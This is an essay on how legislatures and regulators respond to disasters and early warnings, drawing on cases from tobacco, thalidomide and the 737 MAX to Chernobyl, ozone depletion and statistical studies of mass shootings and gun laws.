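By funding doubt, companies keep a dispute going after the evidence should have settled it. The best-documented example is tobacco. By 1950 British researchers had shown that lung cancer patients were much more likely to be smokers than other patients. American cigarette companies responded by setting up a research committee in 1954 and using it to argue that the question remained open, according to Third Bit's essay *Regulation Works*. Enough uncertainty would let politicians put off a decision, so the companies didn't need to prove that cigarettes were safe. Asbestos firms often preferred silence. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote to another company's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".

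At Minamata, funded efforts to cast doubt on the evidence caused a long delay even though latency was fairly short. Before 1930, asbestos regulation was delayed by long latency and weak evidence, with little organised opposition. Neither pattern explains the delay in London very well, because Logan's count was available within months and ministers worried mainly about cost. Governments can also obscure evidence themselves. *Fear of political embarrassment led to government cover up*, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, describes research on how British officials in the 1950s played down evidence that air pollution caused lung cancer.

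### Warnings that proved right, and some that did not

The European Environment Agency collected histories of this kind in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume has fourteen case studies, including asbestos, overfishing and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The second adds leaded petrol, mercury poisoning in Minamata, tobacco and others. The agency asked the authors, many of whom had worked on the hazards, to establish when the first credible warning came, what governments and companies did or failed to do about it, and what losses resulted from their choices.

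The agency concluded that governments often had enough evidence to act years or decades before they did, and that acting earlier would usually have been cheaper. It recommended long-term monitoring, closer attention to what scientists do not know, regulators independent of the industries they oversee, and a willingness to act before proof is complete.

Critics object that the agency chose hazards that had turned out to be real. Anyone who reads only about correct warnings will conclude that governments should heed warnings. If experts issued two hundred equally credible warnings in a decade and ten proved correct, a book about those ten would look just like *Late lessons*, even though acting on all two hundred might be a bad policy.

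In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner responded by collecting 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They judged that only four were: the swine flu scare of 1976 in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. They argued that in most of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or regulators had never acted on the alarm.

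This is a useful check on the critics' lists, but it does not fully answer the objection. Hansen and Tickner counted only alarms that had led to unnecessary regulation, so their definition of a false alarm excluded warnings that were ignored and turned out to be wrong. Some cases also fall between true and false alarms. United Nations University notes that scientists later reduced their estimates of the danger from dioxin at Seveso and at Times Beach, a Missouri town that the US government bought out and evacuated. To find out how often early warnings are right, researchers would have to list the warnings made in a given year, without knowing how they turned out, and follow all of them.

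### Millions of deaths a year

The warnings about air pollution are no longer in doubt. The Health Effects Institute, a research organisation in Boston, estimates in *State of Global Air 2025* that air pollution contributed to 7.9 million deaths in 2023. About 4.9 million were due to fine particles outdoors and 2.8 million to smoke from household fuels, with ozone accounting for most of the rest. In 2014, the World Health Organization had already put the yearly toll at about seven million.

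These totals are statistical estimates. If polluted air raises a city's death rate by 8 percent, 800 of every 10,800 deaths would not have happened that year in clean air, but nobody can tell which 800. Politicians therefore face a very large number of deaths but can identify almost none of the victims.

Rules remain weak in much of the world. A United Nations review in 2021 found that about a third of countries had no legal standard for outdoor air quality. Nearly everyone breathes more fine particles than the World Health Organization recommends. Rich countries have standards but do not always meet them. Mosley reports that most of Britain's urban areas had exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen dioxide since 2010. The Royal College of Physicians estimated in 2016 that outdoor pollution caused around 40,000 early deaths a year in Britain.

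These numbers are hard to reconcile with the threshold hypothesis, unless the threshold is above several million deaths a year. In December 2020 a London coroner ruled that air pollution had contributed to the death of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with severe asthma who had lived near a busy road and died in 2013. She was the first person in Britain to have air pollution listed as a cause of death on a death certificate.

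## Rules that followed few deaths or none

A large death toll may not be necessary to produce rules, and air pollution shows that it is not enough. Congress rewrote American drug law after a poisoning that killed about a hundred people, and again after a disaster that happened mostly in other countries. Governments have also made rules on nuclear power, genetic engineering and the ozone layer when they could attribute few or no deaths to the hazard.

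### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance. The mixture caused kidney failure and killed patients, many of them children with sore throats, within one to three weeks, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981).

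Reports of deaths in Tulsa from Elixir Sulfanilamide reached the American Medical Association on October 11, and its laboratory soon identified the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. The agency could legally seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. If people had taken the recovered elixir and died at the same rate, there would have been roughly 4,000 more deaths.

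A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. Cavers, who had helped to draft it, describes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* how drug makers, advertisers and apple growers (whose fruit carried residues of lead and arsenic) fought over it for five years. In 1936 it failed in the House, mostly because members wanted a different agency to police advertising. Other drugs were killing people during those years. The head of the FDA pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had caused many deaths and cases of blindness and was still causing them, but those scattered deaths had not led Congress to pass the bill.

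The elixir deaths changed what the bill contained. None of the earlier versions required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and Cavers thought the disaster might well have happened even if one of them had passed. Within months of the deaths, members of both houses had introduced bills with this requirement. The Senate passed its version without debate, and the House added its own to the main bill. Cavers did not think Congress would have accepted a general licensing system in 1933.

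Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, discuss the common "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event rouses the public and politicians respond with a law. The 1938 act fits this only partly, because the public hardly noticed it. Newspapers largely ignored the bill, and five months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask about its progress. Opponents also kept fighting the bill after the deaths. In 1938 the apple growers persuaded a House committee to add a clause letting any one of more than eighty district courts block a regulation nationwide, and the Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law. Negotiators changed the clause, and President Roosevelt signed the act on June 25, about eight months after the first reports from Tulsa.

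Cavers, writing soon afterwards, put the death toll at 73 or more, and perhaps over 90. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) gives a later count of 105.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe, Australia and elsewhere prescribed for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries, and many of them died. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug because the company's safety data were inadequate. The clause Congress had added after the elixir deaths allowed her to refuse.

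The company had nevertheless handed out more than 2.5 million tablets for trials. About 20,000 Americans took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA linked the drug to 17 babies born with injuries. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* reports that a later investigation found about 100 American survivors, so the toll known in 1962 was small but probably too low.

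Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his main complaint was about prices, and his bill was losing support. In July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide. Congress removed most of the bill's clauses on prices, and both houses passed the revised version unanimously on October 2. President Kennedy signed it eight days later. According to an FDA oral history, there would probably have been no law without thalidomide.

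The remedy did not match the disaster very well. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The 1962 amendments required the agency's explicit approval, which addressed safety, but they also required companies to prove that a drug worked. As *New Rules for New Drugs* points out, nobody doubted that thalidomide worked. This mismatch is better evidence for the ready-proposal hypothesis than the law's speed is, because a legislature drafting a law in response to the accident would have had little reason to require proof of effectiveness.

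### Collisions over America and two crashes abroad

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. About eighteen minutes earlier, a controller in Salt Lake City received reports that both planes were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line at the same time. The rules did not require him to warn them, because in that airspace the pilots were responsible for seeing each other.

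American aircraft had been colliding in mid-air about once a month. The Federal Aviation Administration's chronology (FAA, 2022) gives 65 collisions between 1950 and 1955, while the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* gives 80. None had involved two large airliners, though the head of the Flight Safety Foundation had warned of such a collision in February 1956. That month, President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis to plan a better air traffic control system.

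The first law, passed in August 1957, paid for modernisation. Curtis had recommended an independent aviation agency that May, but Congress did not create one until after military jets collided with airliners in April and May 1958, killing about 60 people in total. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill on May 21, the day after the second collision, and it became law on August 23. That was nearly twenty-six months after the Grand Canyon collision and three months after the last of the smaller ones. This fits Kristin O'Donovan's finding that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem.

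Once the FAA existed, it could act without a new statute. Soon after another collision killed more than 130 people in New York in December 1960, the agency set a speed limit for aircraft near airports and required pilots to report broken navigation equipment, according to its *A Historical Perspective*.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows more clearly how an agency's powers differ from a legislature's. In October 2018, a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the plane's flight control software wrongly pushed its nose down, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That winter, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day, and others, including the European Union, Britain and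 Australia, followed within 48 hours, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). The FAA at first saw "no basis" for grounding the plane, but grounded it on March 13.

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying despite an estimate of fifteen future crashes, then grounded it after a second crash. That crash made it much more likely that the two shared a cause, and other countries' bans left the FAA isolated. The grounding was also easy to reverse, and airlines had other planes, though it cost them and Boeing billions of dollars.

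Congress took longer, tightening certification more than twenty-one months after the second crash as part of a huge spending act that President Trump signed on December 27, 2020. The FAA had already cleared the MAX to fly again. House investigators blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy as well as weak oversight by the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Eight of the 346 people who died in the two crashes were Americans, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020).

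### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on March 28, 1979, after a cooling failure that operators misread. The average extra radiation dose to people within fifty miles was less than 1 percent of what they receive each year from natural sources. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, judged the harm to health about equal to that of a car accident. But about 140,000 people left their homes, and officials contradicted one another in public. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days before the accident.

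After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set new requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. From August 1980, seventeen months after the accident, each plant had to have an emergency plan covering the area within about ten miles, a distance a federal task force had recommended in December 1978. Within nine months of the accident, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The accident is close to a pure case of what Slovic called signal value, because it killed nobody but revealed that a series of ordinary faults could melt a reactor.

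No treaty followed the accident. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, compares it with Chernobyl and attributes the difference mainly to fallout that crossed borders and to the existence of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could draft treaties. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. On September 26, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions in Vienna. One requires countries to notify others of accidents whose fallout might cross a border, and the other sets out how to ask for and offer help.

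The Soviet Union had reported 31 deaths by then. Later estimates of cancer deaths range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe, but nobody could have counted those in 1986. The Option Space does not mention that the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which gave the treaties a head start.

Both treaties required little of governments, since neither set rules for building or running reactors. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994. The response to the Fukushima accident suggests that these limited demands made the treaties much easier to agree on. After an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, three reactors in Japan melted down. Radiation killed nobody at the time, although the evacuation contributed to the deaths of many elderly people. The international agency was better established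 than in 1986 and the cause was clear, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. The duty to notify already existed, so the obvious next step was binding safety standards, which might have forced countries to rebuild old plants. Switzerland later proposed an amendment along those lines, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration.

National rules did change after the Fukushima accident. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. Germany, where the accident hurt nobody, passed a law within four months to close all its reactors by 2022. It already had a plan, since an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and a later one had extended the deadlines only in late 2010.

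### Rules for harms nobody had seen

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium carrying the wrong gene might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. Researchers discussed safeguards at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

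The guidelines matched precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while the riskiest permitted ones required sealed laboratories, and researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied only to work the institutes funded. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to cover everyone, but none passed. The 1976 rules came quickly partly because they were narrow enough for a funding agency to impose on its own grant holders. The researchers being regulated had also raised the alarm themselves.

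Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research. Morone and Woodhouse call its safety record up to 1988 perfect, which could mean that the guidelines worked or that the danger was never large. The second explanation seems more likely, because the National Institutes of Health repeatedly relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards while the number of experiments grew. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause in some experiments, came to think the pause was a mistake.

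In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light. This would cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when the evidence was still largely theoretical. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foams. Their CFCs also threatened the ozone layer, but spray cans could use another gas or a pump, while refrigerators had no good substitute.

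Governments agreed in Vienna in March 1985 to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, but they did not commit to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that about a third or more of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The Montreal Protocol, signed on September 16, 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

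The Option Space slightly overstates how ready the world was for an agreement when scientists discovered the hole. It argues that nearly everything needed was in place, including profitable substitutes made by DuPont, the largest producer, but DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely. The cause of the hole was also unsettled, and the aircraft measurements that tied it firmly to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that uncontrolled use of CFCs could eventually kill more than three million Americans through skin cancer, so negotiators were responding to a very large toll that was only forecast. Later agreements turned the cuts into a phase-out, and the world has now eliminated about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

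### Which conditions recur

| Rule | Known toll at the decision | Lag | Existing body and draft | Cause | Substitute or cheap remedy | People at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug act, 1938 | At least 73 | 8 months | Both, but not the new-drug clause | Clear within days | Yes, tablets | Patients, many of them children |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | 17 injured babies in the US, thousands abroad | 3 months from press reports | Both | Clear | Yes, other sedatives | Unborn children |
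| Aviation act, 1958 | 128 in 1956, about 60 in 1958 | 26 months from the first, 3 from the last | Weak agency, 1957 plan | Clear | No, costly new equipment | Air passengers |
| 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | 346 | 3 days from the second crash | Agency with power to act | Suspected | Yes, other planes | Air passengers |
| 737 MAX law, 2020 | 346 | 21 months from the second crash | Agency, no bill before the crashes | Clear | Partly | Air passengers |
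| US nuclear emergency plans, 1980 | 0 | 17 months | Both | Clear | Partly | People near plants |
| Chernobyl treaties, 1986 | 31 | 5 months | Both | Clear | Yes, notification | Neighbouring countries |
| Fukushima action plan, 2011 | 0 from radiation | No binding international rule | Agency, no treaty draft | Clear | No | Mainly people in Japan |
| DNA guidelines, 1976 | 0 | 23 months from the letter | Agency, Asilomar proposals | Hypothetical | Yes, weakened bacteria | Laboratory staff, perhaps everyone |
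| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 0 | 28 months from the report of the hole | Both | Probable | Partly | Everyone |

These cases show that governments do not need a minimum number of deaths before they act. They are less useful for showing what leads to a rule, since most are famous because a rule followed. After the Upper Big Branch mine explosion, reformers also had an agency and a bill, but Congress passed nothing.

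In every row, including Fukushima's, an agency already existed. This seems to make fast action possible without making it likely. A draft was nearly always available too. The new-drug clause is a partial exception because it was written after the deaths, but it could be added to a bill that had already been in Congress for four years.

The burden a rule places on governments and companies explains how quickly it was adopted better than the number of deaths does. The same agency banned CFCs in spray cans years before it restricted them in refrigerators. Treaties on notification took the same international body less than five months to produce, while one on reactor safety took eight years. In both cases, the less burdensome rule came first, and the number of deaths did not affect the order.

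A clear cause helped in the drug cases, but the ozone negotiations showed that it was not essential. Who was at risk matters less than one might expect. Politicians may act faster on air travel and medicines because they use both themselves, but they also drive cars and breathe city air, which were regulated more slowly.

### What the rules cost

A quick rule after few deaths may be an overreaction, as Kuran and Sunstein feared. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* makes that case about the 1962 drug amendments. It cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that the number of new drugs was 61 percent below what he would have expected without the law, and argues that patients have died for lack of drugs that companies never developed. Peltzman's figure depends on his projection, and the supply of new drugs was also falling in countries that had not copied the law. Some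 of the older drugs were also not worth having, since the FDA found about three in ten ineffective when it reviewed some 3,400 products from before 1962.

The dispute over nuclear regulation is harder to settle because the alternative to a reactor was often a coal plant. A large reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A common estimate is that air pollution from European coal plants kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, so replacing the reactor with coal would kill about 175 people a year. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by displacing fossil fuels. Utilities cancelled many planned American reactors in the years after Three Mile Island, and regulators approved no new ones until 2012. If this happened because of the reaction to the accident, which killed nobody,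 that reaction could have led to tens of thousands of deaths.

But the industry was already in trouble. Orders for American reactors had fallen from about forty in 1973 to two in 1978, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and interest rates rose. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, calculated in 1981 that the cost of building a reactor, after inflation, had more than doubled between 1971 and 1978. Critics of regulation reply that safety rules were also tightening throughout those years. They may be right, but that tightening began before the accident. The accident added delays and redesigns for the dozens of reactors still under construction, and probably helped to end some marginal projects.

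The safety changes may also have offset part of their cost. American reactors ran at less than 60 percent of capacity in 1980 and at about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Better training and maintenance reduced unplanned shutdowns, although competition in electricity markets also encouraged the improvement. Across about a hundred reactors, an increase of that size produces as much extra electricity as around fifty new reactors running at the old rate.

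Morone and Woodhouse found that supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed on almost nothing except that its regulation was not working. Supporters thought the commission was crippling a vital industry, opponents thought it favoured that industry at the public's expense, and both could point to real failures. The evidence on costs suggests that the rules of 1979 and 1980 did not cause the industry's whole decline. Any judgement of those rules should still count the deaths caused by the coal power that replaced cancelled reactors, even though no one could have named the victims.

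## Statistical studies of how legislatures respond to disasters

Histories of safety law mostly cover disasters that led to a law and rarely mention those that did not, such as the 1913 mine explosion at Dawson, New Mexico. Anyone who relies on these histories will overestimate how often disasters change the law. Statisticians call this problem selecting cases by their outcome.

Chance alone can produce a long list of disasters that seem to have led to laws. Suppose a legislature has a one-in-five chance of passing a mining law in any two-year period, whether or not a mine explodes. About 20 of every 100 explosions will then be followed by a law within two years. A historian who works backwards from the laws will find those 20 explosions and have no reason to look up the other 80.

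A politician who changes position after a disaster may not have changed because of it. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. John McKinney, the area's Republican state senator, later helped negotiate a strict gun law. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2026) scored state legislators by their votes on guns and confirmed that McKinney had become much more favourable to restrictions. But shifts that large were just as common among legislators with no shooting in their districts. McKinney's score fell from 0.40 in 2011 to −0.97 in 2012 and −1.00 in 2013 (lower means stricter), so nearly all of the change came in a year that was almost over when the shooting happened.

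### Comparisons that include the forgotten cases

In an *event study*, researchers decide in advance what counts as a disaster and include every case that qualifies, even forgotten ones. They align the cases by setting the date of each disaster as day zero, then compare legislative activity before and after. If activity was already rising before day zero, the disaster probably did not start the increase.

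Something else may have changed around the time of the disaster, such as the party in power. A *difference-in-differences* comparison accounts for some of these changes by including places that had no disaster. Suppose one state introduces 16 gun bills in the year before a shooting and 21 in the year after, while states without a shooting go from 16 to 18. The first state has five more bills, but two of them would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is three. This assumes that without the shooting, the state would have followed the same trend as the others. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the trends matched before the shooting.

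The comparison between states misses national responses, which often matter most after a famous disaster. If a shooting leads every state to introduce three more bills, the estimated effect is zero because the increase is the same everywhere.

### More bills

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin's *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019, published in a journal in 2020) covers 169 public mass shootings that each killed at least four people, and all 20,409 gun bills the researchers could find in state legislatures between 1990 and 2014. In the year after a shooting, legislators in that state introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 more in an average state. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis a thousand times with invented shootings.

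Each additional death raised the number of bills by about 2.3 percent. At that rate, a shooting that kills five people leads to 12 percent more bills, and one that kills twenty leads to 58 percent more. This is some of the best evidence for the proportional hypothesis, but it covers only the death tolls of single events and only bills proposed, not laws passed.

The total number of gun deaths had much less influence. The 940 people who died in these shootings accounted for about one in 900 gun deaths in the United States over the period. Luca and colleagues estimate that one death in a mass shooting affects the number of bills as much as about 125 ordinary gun homicides. This comparison of concentrated and dispersed deaths is unusually direct because the weapon is the same, but it is imperfect because the victims differ in other ways and ordinary homicides do not occur at random.

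Earlier drafts put the multiple lower, at 66 in one quoted by Law Street Media and at 80 in Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2016). The multiple is unstable because it comes from dividing one estimate by another that is close to zero. Conference slides by Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra put the effect of ordinary homicides at 0.014 in one version of the model and 0.011 in another, and that difference is the main reason the multiple rises from about 96 to 130. The margin of error around 0.011 runs from below zero to about 0.105, which would make the multiple only 14. Mass shootings seem to have far more influence per death than ordinary homicides, but 125 is a rough guess at how much more.

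About one in six of these bills became law. Fortune (2019) counted at least 22 gun bills introduced in Congress in the month and a half after Sandy Hook, and none passed.

### The same votes

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, tested whether members of the US House of Representatives became more willing to vote for environmental rules after a disaster. He used 380 votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had picked out as important. Fifteen came soon after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989. Kahn compared each member's votes on these fifteen with the same member's other environmental votes that year. On average, members were less likely to take the environmental side after a disaster. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to move towards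 that side.

Kahn lists the result of each vote, so it is possible to compare the disasters. The averages in the table come from his tallies.

| Disaster | Deaths known at the time | Votes | Average share for the environmental side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Love Canal, 1978 | None confirmed | 3 | 68% |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0 | 4 | 44% |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Over 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 | 3 | 37% |
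| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | None in the spill | 4 | 56% |

The share does not rise with the number of deaths. The subject of the vote seems to have mattered more, since the environmental side won only one of the seven votes on nuclear power but seven of the other eight. In polls, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 percent in the month before the Three Mile Island accident to 46 percent in the month after. The House still rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits by 254 to 135.

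In UCLA's *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, Kahn suggests that environmentalists ask for much more after a disaster, and that moderates who would have supported a milder measure then vote no. He also stresses that the disasters did not reduce regulation. Congress held more hearings after them, and some of the measures it considered passed easily. After Three Mile Island, the House voted 350 to 10 for more money to train nuclear inspectors. In November 1989 it passed an oil-spill bill by 375 to 5, and a version of that bill became law seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. The League had not picked either vote, so neither is among the fifteen. All but one of those fifteen votes were on amendments.

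Kahn's average is hard to interpret because the disasters changed what members were voting on. A fall in support could mean that members had become less sympathetic or that the proposals had become more ambitious.

Chen and Kappelman avoid much of this problem by comparing legislators who voted on the same gun bills. They scored 14,585 state legislators between 2011 and 2022 on how favourable each was to restrictions compared with their colleagues. They then compared 90 legislators whose districts had one of 53 mass shootings with legislators whose districts had none.

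The average change was 0.024 points, on a scale where legislators typically differ from the average by about 0.7. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.105 to 0.152, which rules out all but fairly small shifts. Neither Democrats nor Republicans moved. Shootings in schools and shootings that killed nine or more people had no more effect than others. Districts that had a shooting did not later elect legislators with different views on guns.

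Several legislators told Chen and Kappelman in interviews that they had wanted to use the moment after a shooting to get something done. One Republican in California said that party leaders had threatened to make support for gun control cost "$1,000,000 per Tweet", a claim the researchers could not confirm.

The scores rank legislators against their colleagues, so they would barely change if a shooting moved a whole legislature in the same direction. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a shooting has no particular effect on the local legislator than that it has no effect on any legislator. Another limitation is that legislators can vote only on bills that reach them. After a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, two Republican state representatives broke with their party to advance a bill raising the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles from 18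 to 21. The bill still failed, as Kappelman and Chen note in an article about their research.

### Laws, sometimes in the opposite direction

Luca and colleagues also looked at the 3,199 gun bills that became law. After a mass shooting, Republican-controlled legislatures passed roughly twice as many laws loosening gun rules. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* gives the increase in the study's published version as 120 percent. Democratic-controlled legislatures showed no clear change, and laws tightening gun rules did not clearly increase under either party.

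The one exception is that after shootings that killed ten or more people, legislatures passed more laws tightening gun rules, whichever party controlled them. This could support the threshold hypothesis, but it rests on only 11 cases, each covering one state in one year.

The direction of a law was also hard to judge. Two people read a summary of each law, and they agreed that it tightened or loosened the rules in only 37 percent of cases. A simple count of laws also gives a ban on a type of rifle the same weight as a minor change to permits. Some states both tightened and loosened their rules. In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Within a month, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle, and the following year it allowed more teachers to carry guns.

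The data end in 2014, and the pattern may have changed since. In 2020, states passed 42 laws tightening gun rules and 14 loosening them, according to UCLA Anderson Review. By then, supporters of gun control had built large organisations of their own, one of which grew out of the response to Sandy Hook. Such a change would fit Olson's and Wilson's theories, in which the organised side gets to use the disaster.

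Gun laws in one country are a narrow basis for a general rule. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, looked for a link between disasters and policy in 85 countries. They took records of floods, earthquakes, storms and similar events from a database of 10,976 disasters since 1970. To measure policy, they used reports in which governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 tasks in a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk. They checked whether countries that suffered more than usual between 2007 and 2011 improved their scores more in the next four years.

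Deaths, economic losses, the number of people affected and the number of disasters all had a very weak, slightly negative relationship with improvement in national risk reduction measures. Chile and Japan both had far more deaths than their long-term averages, mainly from earthquakes and tsunamis, but Chile reported the second-largest improvement of any country and Japan reported none. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt concludes that researchers need to look at the politics that follow a disaster.

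The scores are a crude measure, though. Japan's score did not change even though the country replaced its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident. Governments graded themselves, and a disaster may make officials grade more harshly because it exposes preparations that did not work. If so, a country could improve its policies and report no progress. The study is good evidence against a strong, general link between death tolls and reform, but it could easily miss a few important reforms after the worst events.

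### Inspections and safer mines

A disaster can also change how strictly a government enforces existing laws. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) compared disasters with smaller fatal accidents in American coal mines between 2000 and 2014. Five disasters, including Sago and Upper Big Branch, killed 68 people. Smaller accidents killed another 227, nearly always one at a time.

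In the year after a small fatal accident at a mine, federal inspectors visited that mine 31 percent more often. Minor accidents there later fell by 14 percent, but deaths and serious injuries did not clearly change.

For the disasters, the researchers looked at the other mines in the same state. Inspectors did not visit these mines more than usual, but in the second year after the disaster, minor accidents fell by 18 percent and deaths by 80 percent. The mines also produced 11 percent less coal per hour of work, and the number of coal mining managers in the state rose. This is probably because owners had seen that a disaster could bring a company public anger and prosecutions, and put more effort into avoiding one.

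The 80 percent figure is probably too high. Deaths were also unusually low in some of the months before the disasters, and the estimate is based on only five events. In an earlier version of the study, Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated the fall at 68 percent. The improvement in safety did not last beyond the second year. The researchers estimated that the lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the avoided deaths and injuries.

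Because the method compares states with one another, it also leaves out anything Congress did for the whole country, such as passing the MINER Act after Sago. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020), an event study of the large fines that the act introduced for "flagrant" violations, found that injuries fell by 20 percent after inspectors cited a mine for such a violation.

### How a law can change when no votes do

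Shootings lead to more bills, and sometimes more laws, without changing how legislators vote. To see how this can happen, suppose 55 of a legislature's 100 members already favour a safety rule, but the leaders have never found time for a vote. An accident moves the rule up the agenda, and within months it passes 55 to 45, though no member has changed their mind. If only 45 members had favoured the rule, the same accident would have led to a lot of speeches and several new bills, but the rule would have been defeated.

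Something similar happened after the Sandy Hook shooting, when two legislatures responded differently to the same deaths. Connecticut's Democratic-controlled legislature passed a strict gun law in less than four months. In the US Senate, a proposal to require more background checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

On this account, deaths mainly affect when a legislature takes up a problem, and the result depends on how much support a proposal already has. This is close to Kingdon's view that a recognised problem also needs a ready proposal and favourable politics. It would also explain why disasters look so powerful in case histories, which cover the legislatures that had enough votes.

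### How closely guns and floods resemble new technology

Guns are a poor model for a new technology in at least two ways. Most American politicians decided what they thought about guns long ago, and they learn little about how guns work from a mass shooting, so it has low signal value in Slovic's terms. The two parties also draw opposite lessons from a shooting, since some Republicans think that more people should carry guns. Nobody responded to the elixir deaths of 1937 by proposing to make untested medicines easier to sell.

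Natural hazards also differ in that governments cannot ban or recall them, and there is usually no manufacturer to blame. Much of the cost of preparing falls on the government. Weak responses to shootings and floods are therefore only limited evidence about what would follow an accident with an unfamiliar machine. The signal-value hypothesis predicts weak responses to familiar hazards anyway.

Legislatures probably also respond differently to concentrated and dispersed deaths from new technologies, as the history of black lung suggests, but the exact ratio for guns is unlikely to apply elsewhere.

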